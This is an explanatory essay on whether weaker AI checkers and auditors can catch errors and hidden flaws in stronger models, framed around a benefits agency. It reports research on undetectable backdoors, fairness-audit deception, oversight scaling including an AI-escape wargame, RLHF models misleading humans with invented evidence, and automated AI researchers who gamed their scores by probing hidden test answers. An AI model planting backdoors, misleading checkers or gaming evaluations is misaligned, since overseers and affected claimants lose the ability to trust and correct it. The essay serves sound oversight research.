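Producers can also hide flaws in AI models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on random applications and finds it accurate. But the company has secretly built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making small changes, for example to the last digits of the amount requested. It sells this service to borrowers.

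Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain hidden behaviours. A trainer can hide such behaviour in any model if the checker has only black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and see outputs. The checker couldn't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. For a few specific training methods, the behaviour stays hidden even from a checker who has the whole model and its training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that hidden behaviour can also be undetectable in a class of deeper networks, even when the checker has full access to the model.

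As with the loans, a more capable checker would do no better unless it could break the cryptography. The trainer's advantage comes from holding a secret, so it would keep that advantage over a regulator with an equally good model. The theorem therefore counts against premise 4, that checks hold against a producer trying to pass them, but it does not suggest that regulators could solve the problem by matching the institution's AI.

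The theorem is about what a trainer could do on purpose. It doesn't show how often trainers do this, or that a model's accidental biases are equally hard to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a case where the person hiding the behaviour has no such advantage. Suppose an outsider slips false examples into an honest agency's training data, and the model learns from their labels to approve applications with a secret feature. Because the training process could learn the feature from those examples, a checker with the model and as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no hidden behaviour both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

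But the checker first needs examples that trigger the behaviour, and it may get them only after something has gone wrong. The result also doesn't cover an agency that trains its own model and wants to hide something, because such an agency can change the model in other ways.

### Removing it without finding it

Some methods for removing hidden behaviour, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), require the defender to find the trigger first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without finding the trigger. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

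Their simplest example is a faulty arithmetic program. Suppose it adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, including 27 + 58. To find that sum, you pick a random number, such as 40, and ask the program for 27 + 40 (67) and 58 − 40 (18). Then you ask for 67 + 18 and get 85. The program's error on 27 + 58 can't affect this result because you never ask for that sum. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, and if you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, you will almost always get the right sum.

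Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models when the true answers are close to a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a short decision tree. Their methods need only black-box access to the model. In one of their examples, a tax authority buys a fraud-screening model with a secret list of people it always clears and another of people it usually flags. The authority could put the researchers' procedure between the taxpayers and the model.

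This would help an honest agency that doesn't trust its supplier. If the agency itself is the suspect, someone else has to run the procedure, because the agency could skip it. The method also works best where the true rule is simple, and disability decisions probably don't follow a simple rule.

### One explanation, or several

A claimant usually receives one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will hide it by blaming their shoes.

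An explanation such as "we refused you because your savings exceed £6,000" implies that the agency refuses everyone with savings above that amount. The claimant can check that her savings exceed £6,000 and that the agency refused her, but not whether it applies the same rule to everyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an institution can always find an innocent rule that fits a single case, so a single explanation can't rule out discrimination.

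However, the false explanations must conflict somewhere. If every stated rule were true, two people who differed only in ethnicity would get the same decision, but the hidden rule gives some of these pairs different decisions. A second claimant who was paid despite having £7,000 in savings would show that the £6,000 limit was a lie.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an observer who collects several explanations still has a low chance of finding a conflict in practice. A large group would do better, because the number of pairs to compare grows with roughly the square of its size. Ten claimants can compare 45 pairs of explanations, and 1,000 claimants can compare 499,500. If one pair in 100,000 revealed a contradiction, the larger group would expect to find about five. But the explanations have to be specific, because a statement such as "Our overall assessment was unfavourable" implies no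 rule that another case could contradict.

### Misleading fairness audits

An institution can also mislead an auditor with genuine files. Suppose the agency approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 70% of everyone else. An auditor asks for 1,000 files from the group, and the agency hands over 700 approvals and 300 refusals, so the group's approval rate appears to match everyone else's. If the auditor had drawn the files at random from a complete list, about 600 would have been approvals, and more than 650 would have been very unlikely.

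A random sample can still mislead an auditor who compares only averages. The agency could approve 70% of each group while refusing every wheelchair user in one of them. To notice this, the auditor would have to think of comparing the approval rates of wheelchair users in the two groups.

The agency could also give the auditor a simple, fair model and present it as a summary of the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan report that another research team calls such misleading explanations "rationalization". Even if the simple model matched 99% of the agency's decisions, the other 1% would be 10,000 decisions a year, enough to hide a rule against a small group.

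### What each kind of access shows

Audits of AI systems usually rely on black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it lets the auditor try new inputs on the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more. Access to the system's workings and development records would let them answer different questions.

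| Access | What a checker can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The error rate on random cases; whether changing one detail changes a decision | Rules that depend on rare inputs |
| The system's workings | Which information the system receives; every rule, if people can read the rules | Whether a large model contains well-hidden behaviour |
| Development records | Which data and instructions the developers used; which faults they knew about | Anything they left out or falsified |

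*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the system that decides real cases and the system behaves the same way when tested, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. An auditor can reduce both risks by sending test applications through the ordinary channel, where they look like any other application. The agency could also commit to one model and prove that that model produced both the test results and the real decisions.

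Development records can reveal a deliberate flaw that no test of the model would find. A lawyer who reads an instruction to "reduce approvals in the northern district" knows what to test, even if she doesn't understand the model. But a mostly automated agency may have few people who could write or leak such a message.

### Allowing only checkable systems

If testing can't find every flaw, a regulator could permit only systems that people can check. The agency might have to decide from a published table of rules, or use a model that receives only approved information in a fixed format. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper, tax cheats exploit a hidden flaw by changing how they write an address, such as from "East" to "E". An independent program that put every address into the same format would stop this, but not a hidden rule that depended on real facts about the applicant.

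Theory gives some support for limiting the kinds of model an institution may use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which an attacker hides a flaw that a randomly chosen input triggers. It found that defence is impossible for types of model complex enough that their workings can be disguised. Otherwise, when computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning the model's task from examples.

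A readable system can still depend on a part that checkers can't read. For example, the published table might say "pay if the severity score is 7 or more" while a large model produces the score. Anyone could check the table, but the scoring could contain a hidden rule. A requirement that the system be checkable therefore has to cover everything that feeds into the decision.

These requirements also have drawbacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that proving a model was trained correctly takes considerably more work than training it. They add that such proofs suit a supplier who provides only computing power, and are much harder to use when the supplier also provides the expertise. Zuckerman's prescribed patterns spread the lemons somewhat less well than the best random ones, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify the random ones.

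*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) describes a trade-off between safety and performance, and warns that competing developers may trade improvements in safety for better performance. Competing banks could therefore find it hard to keep using checkable designs unless all of them have to. This pressure is weaker for a benefits agency because it has no competitors.

None of these works measures how much accuracy a benefits agency would lose, but suppose its model gets 1% of disability decisions wrong and a readable table would get 3% wrong. If all million cases involved disability, replacing the model with the table would add 20,000 mistakes a year. Auditors could instead keep the model and test it on copies of 2,995 randomly chosen applications, changing only the ethnicity. If no decision changed, they could be 95% confident that changing ethnicity would affect fewer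 than 0.1% of decisions, or 1,000 a year.

The model would be the better choice here if only the number of errors mattered. The table might still be fairer if claimants could use it to recognise mistakes and win their appeals, or if the law treats one case of deliberate discrimination as worse than many honest errors. A regulator could measure the real difference by comparing the model's and the table's decisions on a sample of cases with those of an independent panel of doctors. Training models to write answers that weaker checkers can follow might reduce the loss.

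### The claim that there is no hidden rule

The agency's third claim, "no hidden rule disadvantages a group", rules out everything from a broad bias to a rule aimed at a few people. Outsiders can find a broad bias with black-box access, random samples and data on the claimants' ethnicity or other group membership, even without a better model than the agency's. But their tests may never trigger a rule that depends on a rare combination of answers, and if the agency has hidden the rule well enough, they may not find it even with access to the model itself.

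The agency could make a narrower claim that outsiders can check, such as "the system that decides your case never receives your name, ethnicity or address". An auditor could confirm this from the program that prepares the applications, if the agency can prove it uses that program for every case. This would rule out a secret list of names, but not a rule against people with a certain illness and work history, even if most of them belong to one ethnic group. To show that it has no such rule, the agency would need a decision process that outsiders can read from start to finish.

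## How often do weaker models catch the errors of stronger ones?

A producer that hides a flaw on purpose is the hardest case for a checker, but most wrong decisions at a benefits agency would be ordinary mistakes. Researchers can measure how often one AI model notices another's mistakes. Their results bear on the argument for weaker checkers, which holds only if the capability needed to check work stays fixed as the producer becomes more capable.

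### Stronger producers make less visible errors

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 models answer questions from 12 benchmarks (standard test sets), and then had each model judge answers from all 15. They used 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 reasoning problems, all with known answers. Each checker saw the question and the producer's answer with its working, then wrote an assessment ending in "correct" or "incorrect". It had no critic to point out problems.

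| What changes | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Problems get easier | Rises steadily | No clear trend |
| Producer gets stronger | Rises slightly, from mostly above 70% towards 100% | Falls sharply, in one case from 68% to 17% |
| Checker gets stronger | The average of the two rates usually rises | But on hard maths problems that average stalls at about 65% |

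Checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which explains the result in the first row. On harder problems their own answer was more often wrong, so they rejected correct ones. On the hard problems, 39% of the false rejections by OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a mistake in its own solution. A checker that works this way benefits little from checking being easier than producing, because it also produces an answer.

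The second row shows the central finding. The checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong answers often contained bad arithmetic or contradicted themselves. A strong model was more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently, so its answer contained no obvious errors. Rejection rates also fell as models got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker.

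Stronger producers also make fewer errors, so a lower detection rate doesn't mean that more errors remain after checking. Suppose a weak model gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong and a strong one gets 100 wrong. With the detection rates above, the checker would miss 96 of the weak model's errors and 83 of the strong model's. The institution's work would be slightly better with the strong model, but the checker would catch only 17 errors instead of 204, so outsiders would be relying almost entirely on the producer being right.

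Using a better checker does not always help much. On problems of medium difficulty, the checker's accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its ability to solve such problems. On hard ones, extra ability improved accuracy little or not at all, and on the hard reasoning problems checkers did worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the small Qwen2.5-7B as a filter that discards answers it judges wrong. When the producer was strong, the two were about equally useful because neither helped much. Filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points.

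Filtering helped most with weaker producers. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. An agency could therefore choose a less capable model whose mistakes are easier to see and lose little accuracy, as long as somebody runs the filter.

### What newer models change

All 15 of these models are now old. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger model and with two models that reason at length before answering, although the two reasoning models caught more errors on easy problems. Someone would need to rerun the whole experiment with 2026 models to learn whether detection still falls as steeply.

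*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on both writing and judging mathematical proofs. When GPT-5.5 failed to prove something, the most common cause was a bad choice of strategy. Faulty reasoning steps and badly structured arguments made up 30% of its failures, but 88% of the errors in the invalid proofs it accepted. Part of the difference may come from which errors the test proofs contained. Still, a model that rarely makes a certain mistake can evidently overlook it in someone else's work, so even a checker as capable as the producer may miss a lot.

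Some checkers also accept answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. These are older models, and a developer can fix a known trick quickly, but a producer under pressure to pass will look for another.

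### Checkers that write a program

An outsider could ask a model to write a program that checks a million files, instead of having the model read them all. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models write such programs. Its 222 tasks were jobs for AI agents, such as calling the right software functions, changing a customer's records or repairing code. For each task, a model received the agent's instructions and had to write a program that would pass all valid work and fail everything else. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included correct work done in unusual ways, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

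The score is the percentage of valid work accepted plus the percentage of invalid work rejected, minus 100. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. When every model used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, its developer's own software.

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Their programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid cases, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. Some valid work failed to pass because a program crashed or gave no verdict, but for every model, most of these failures were explicit rejections. In one banking task, the program rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. The model had never checked that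 its program would pass a complete correct solution.

Models that read answers and judge them usually err the other way, accepting wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. One model in *Checking the Checkers* accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A plausible reason is that fluent reasoning can persuade a model that reads it, whereas a program rejects whatever its author didn't foresee. For example, if the author of a program for checking benefit claims expects every income to come with a payslip, the program will reject claims from self-employed people who sent in proper accounts.

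Many of these faults are easy to find. For nine of the models, Yin and colleagues traced 88% to 96% of the false rejections to programs that rejected every case they were given for their task. A claimants' association could expose such a program by running it on one decision the association knows is correct. To find subtler faults, it would need several correct decisions of different kinds, including unusual ones.

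People also write faulty checkers. The researchers started with 267 tasks that already had checking programs, and dropped 45 because the program or its answer key was faulty. In 35 of those 45, the program counted tests as passed when they had never run.

*VerifierBench* uses hidden cases that the researchers constructed rather than errors collected from a stronger model, so it doesn't measure the effect of a capability gap. It does show that even the best current models can't be left to write the checks unsupervised.

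### How the odds fall as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to draw a curve for how a checker's chance of success depends on the capability gap. They treated checking as a game between a checker and a producer that is trying to get past it, and gave each model a rating as in chess. If the producer's rating at the game is *d* points above the checker's, the checker wins with probability

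1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. It is 24% when the producer leads by 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

But *d* is a lead at one particular game, and the gap that matters to outsiders is in general capability. Engels and colleagues therefore related game rating to general capability with a line that has up to three parts. The line is flat while a model is too weak to play the game at all, then climbs steadily, and goes flat again once further ability is no use, as in noughts and crosses. Each game has one such line for producers and another for checkers, and every general improvement in AI favours whichever has the steeper line.

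As their measure of general capability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. At a gap of 400 points on that scale, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | The checker's job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
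| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These rates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, but the chain works only if every step does. Suppose a producer and a checker of equal general capability are also evenly matched at the game, and that points on the two scales are equivalent. Then checking across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step, and 24% × 24%, or about 6%, in two steps of 200. If the game instead gives the checker a 400-point advantage at equal capability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58%, so intermediate models help only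 where the game already favours the checker.

The results of the code game don't fit easily with the finding about less visible errors. Stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker models. Engels and colleagues say that many of these faults would have been obvious to a person, so the game may have been too simple to reward subtlety.

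The models acted as adversaries only because they were instructed to, and people's votes on a website are a rough measure of capability, so the table should not be read as a forecast for real institutions.

### How far behind are open models?

Citizens' groups and many regulators would probably rely on open models, which anyone can download and run, while institutions could pay for the best closed ones. The best open model in *VerifierBench*, Kimi K3, scored 53.4. With the same agent software, it was 8.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The open models' lag on this task was modest in October 2026.

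People usually describe the distance between open and closed models as a lag in months, which can't be converted into Chatbot Arena rating points. Neither can benchmark points. Measuring the gap on the Arena scale would require current ratings for both models. A 50-point lead would mean that people prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Even with those ratings, the success rates would depend on trend lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to much older models. A group that has only a laptop would also have to use a far smaller model than the open leaders, so its gap would be wider.

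### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Training, as well as a capability gap, can make errors harder to see. Developers often train models on human ratings, using a second model that learns to predict which answers people will approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more persuasive.

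They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, and to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Training raised people's approval of the models' work but barely changed how often the work was correct. When the models' answers about a passage were wrong, people accepted them 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after it. With ratings from Chatbot Arena instead, false acceptances rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, they rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. People spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the earlier work, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

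The trained models had become better at backing up wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval had caused the problem.

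The models were tiny by today's standards, and people with more time might have done better. But later research has found a similar problem when AI models do the rating. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained to get high scores from a checker that rated each step of its reasoning. When researchers reworded the model's answers, 43% of its apparent improvement vanished, so much of what it had learned was a style that the checker scored highly. A benefits agency could cause the same problem by rewarding its model for refusal letters that claimants don't appeal.

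### Training a model for a weak checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to use training for the opposite purpose, to make a strong model's answers easier for a weak one to check. They worked at OpenAI with school maths problems that had known answers. Each round of training had two stages:

1. A small checker learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
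2. A large producer practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The sneaky solutions then go into the checker's training for the next round. Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. (The known answers supplied the truth here, whereas in weak-to-strong training the strong model learns from the weaker one's own labels.)

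The solutions also became easier for people to check, although people took no part in the training. In later rounds, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful ones faster and more accurately. For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging that model's solutions.

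Kirchner and his co-authors call the loss in accuracy a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility*, the method achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. If training for correctness raised a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, the readable version would reach 85% and make 150 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 100. Fewer errors would remain after checking only if the checkers' miss rate fell by more than a third.

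The size of the checker also mattered. Training worked when the checker was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the producer. With a ten-thousandth, the process became unstable and produced weak models with unclear solutions. It also failed to produce clear solutions when the checker was as large as the producer. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that the smallest checkers were unable to check the work, and that the equal-sized ones failed because a producer can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself.

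This is some of the best experimental support for weak checkers, since even a very large gap didn't prevent checking within that range. But the producer has to go through the training, so outsiders would need the agency or its supplier to cooperate. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are scarce for disability decisions.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to avoid the loss in accuracy. They train one model only to find correct solutions and a second to rewrite those solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, which means the first model doesn't have to sacrifice correctness for clarity. In an agency, the rewritten version might not describe how the first model reached its decision, so a checker couldn't use it to rule out a hidden rule.

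### When checkers share the producer's mistakes

Using several checkers catches more errors than using one, but it helps much less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose five checkers each accept 20% of wrong claims. If their errors are independent, all five will accept the same wrong claim only about once in 3,100 times. But suppose one wrong claim in ten is of a kind that all five always accept, and each accepts about 11% of the other wrong claims. Each checker still accepts 20% overall, but all five now accept about one wrong claim in ten, over 300 times as many as before. Adding a sixth checker that always accepts the same kind of claim would hardly change that rate.

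*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out the theory of such blind spots. It concludes that anyone testing a checker should use the producer's own errors, because a checker can excel at spotting random mistakes and still miss the ones a particular producer tends to make. For the benefits agency, decisions that people overturned on appeal would be a better test than errors an auditor made up, although they would leave out errors that nobody appealed.

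Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design did so more often. More accurate models did too, so a checker may become less independent as it becomes more capable.

The overlap is greatest when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each one. Models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot. A claimants' association should therefore avoid checking the agency's decisions with the model that made them.

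Choosing a different company's model may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as closely related between AI judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but the tasks differed. The earlier work mainly used multiple-choice questions, while the later paper used judgements about which answer people prefer, and similar training may have given the models the same preferences.

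Even a different kind of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unclear marking rules or disagreement among the human markers, but the researchers couldn't separate the possible causes.

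*Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading AI judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that comes to two. A regulator who reports that nine models approved a decision would be greatly overstating the evidence.

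Comparing answers from different models works better when each model solves the problem without seeing the others' work. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used four models from different developers to choose among 12 candidate answers that one of the models had produced. On 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition, the panel chose the right answer 17 times, compared with 11 for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. Wrong answers to such problems tend to differ from each other, so agreement is a good sign that an answer is right. But all four models agreed on the same wrong answer for 3.0% of a set of graduate science questions, 4.0% of a set of olympiad maths problems and 14.3% of a broad set of academic questions, and looking for disagreement could not detect those errors.

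Liu's panel also has to solve each problem again, so its members need roughly the producer's ability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a method that needs much less computation. Their checker reads the producer's answer once, and a program measures how improbable each word is according to the checker. On a broad test of academic knowledge, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a measure of the producer's own uncertainty. The size of the capability gap between checker and producer made no clear difference on that test, and a checker could work well with a producer of the same size from a different model family.

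That is encouraging for people with small models, but the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly tested checkers at least as large as the producer. They don't show that a small model would find a much stronger one's errors surprising. At 73%, the measure is also too unreliable to decide a case. A claimants' association could use it to choose which files a person reads first, after testing it on decisions by the agency's model that the association already knows are wrong.

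## What do experiments with weak supervisors of strong models show?

A regulator whose model keeps missing the agency's mistakes could switch to a stronger one. But someone would have to train the stronger model to judge disability cases, and the available supervisors may be worse at judging them than the model could be. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels (answers to example cases) given by a weaker model or person, in the hope that it will outperform its supervisor.

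At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small models standing in for people and large models standing in for future AI that outperforms them. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on examples with correct answers, and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
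3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it can do. This is the ceiling.

The result is the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Because the measure is a ratio, a student that gains one point out of a possible two also scores 0.5.

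### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
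| Reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their teachers, although their training only rewarded them for copying the teacher's labels. On the language questions, the typical score for the weakest teacher and largest student rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. Using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, helped on chess but made little difference on the language questions and none on reward modelling.

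The poor result on reward modelling matters most for a benefits agency, because the best benefits policy depends on what people want. So does the better of two replies, unlike the best move in a chess puzzle. Later researchers have improved the training, but *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the performance gap.

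### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a far higher score on a task much like reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong student model with a weak teacher. The student, with 4 billion parameters, had to learn from a teacher with 0.5 billion which of two chat replies people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. The copies used a total of 800 hours of machine time, which cost about $18,000.

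The comparison favours the AI researchers, because they could invent new methods while the humans adjusted existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 may reflect a good fit to those particular questions.

Trying the methods on other tasks gives a better idea of their value. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was still twice what the human researchers' methods achieved. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

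Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, but the improvement was only half a point, small enough to be chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the most effective method, but the detailed account shows that it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Anthropic may therefore never have tried the 0.97 method on a model that large. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet's own preferences too crudely.

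Some of the AI researchers gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On coding, where the student had to predict whether a program worked, another ran the programs. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected, but its researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. A second test set didn't reliably expose them, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on that set.

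The study also offers some support for the idea that checking is easier than producing. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. But they are specialists in the subject, and they expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward AI agents only for results.

### How a student can beat its teacher

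Suppose 100 similar applications should all be approved, but the teacher refuses 30 of them, so it is 70% accurate. If nothing in the files distinguishes those 30 from the other 70, the simplest rule for the student to learn is to approve applications like these, which gets all 100 right. But if the 30 are the self-employed applicants, the student can learn to refuse self-employed people and repeat every mistake.

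Burns and colleagues ran a controlled version of this comparison with science questions. In one test they flipped correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it had learned from. In another, the labels were equally accurate but came from a teacher that used a subset of the student's own information. The student could reproduce this teacher's mistakes, and it hardly improved on the teacher. Real teachers fall somewhere in between. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, which helps explain why plain training worked as well as it did.

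Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the explanation exact for a simple kind of student, whose predictions are a weighted sum of features. Such a student inherits only the part of the teacher's error that it can express with its features, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one to learn from. In one of their examples, teachers in two situations have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 6 when it can express the largest part of the teachers' error and 3 when it can't.

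A student doesn't need to be more capable than its teacher to improve on it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for simple linear models of equal capacity. The student learns too little if it has too few labels, but in some of their settings too many labels can also make it worse, because it then has enough information to reproduce the teacher's noise. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same decline in language models.

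Burns and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run. When the capability gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 0.15 on the language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

### What the student already knew

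The measure also gives the teacher credit for knowledge the student had before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report the accuracy of untrained students on general-knowledge questions, which shows how large this effect can be:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 0.6 billion parameters | 52.6% | 0 |
| Student, 14 billion parameters, before any training | 79.4% | 0.78 |
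| The same student after training on the teacher's labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| The same student after training on correct answers | 87.0% | 1 |

The student would score 0.78 even without training, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter measure that counts only improvement over the untrained student. By that measure, training on the teacher's labels produced 87% of the improvement that training on correct answers did.

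This fits the usual rationale for the method. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers typically assume that the strong model already represents the task well and that the supervisor only has to draw out what the model knows. A large model has read a great deal about science, so a few imperfect labels may be enough to show it that people want correct answers to science questions. But training cannot draw out a claimant's real income if the model never received her employer's records.

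### When the method fails

Systematic errors are the most obvious danger, as with the self-employed applicants. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes strong models that become confidently wrong where the weak model is unsure. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a weak model with bad aims as well as limited ability can pass those aims to the strong model too.

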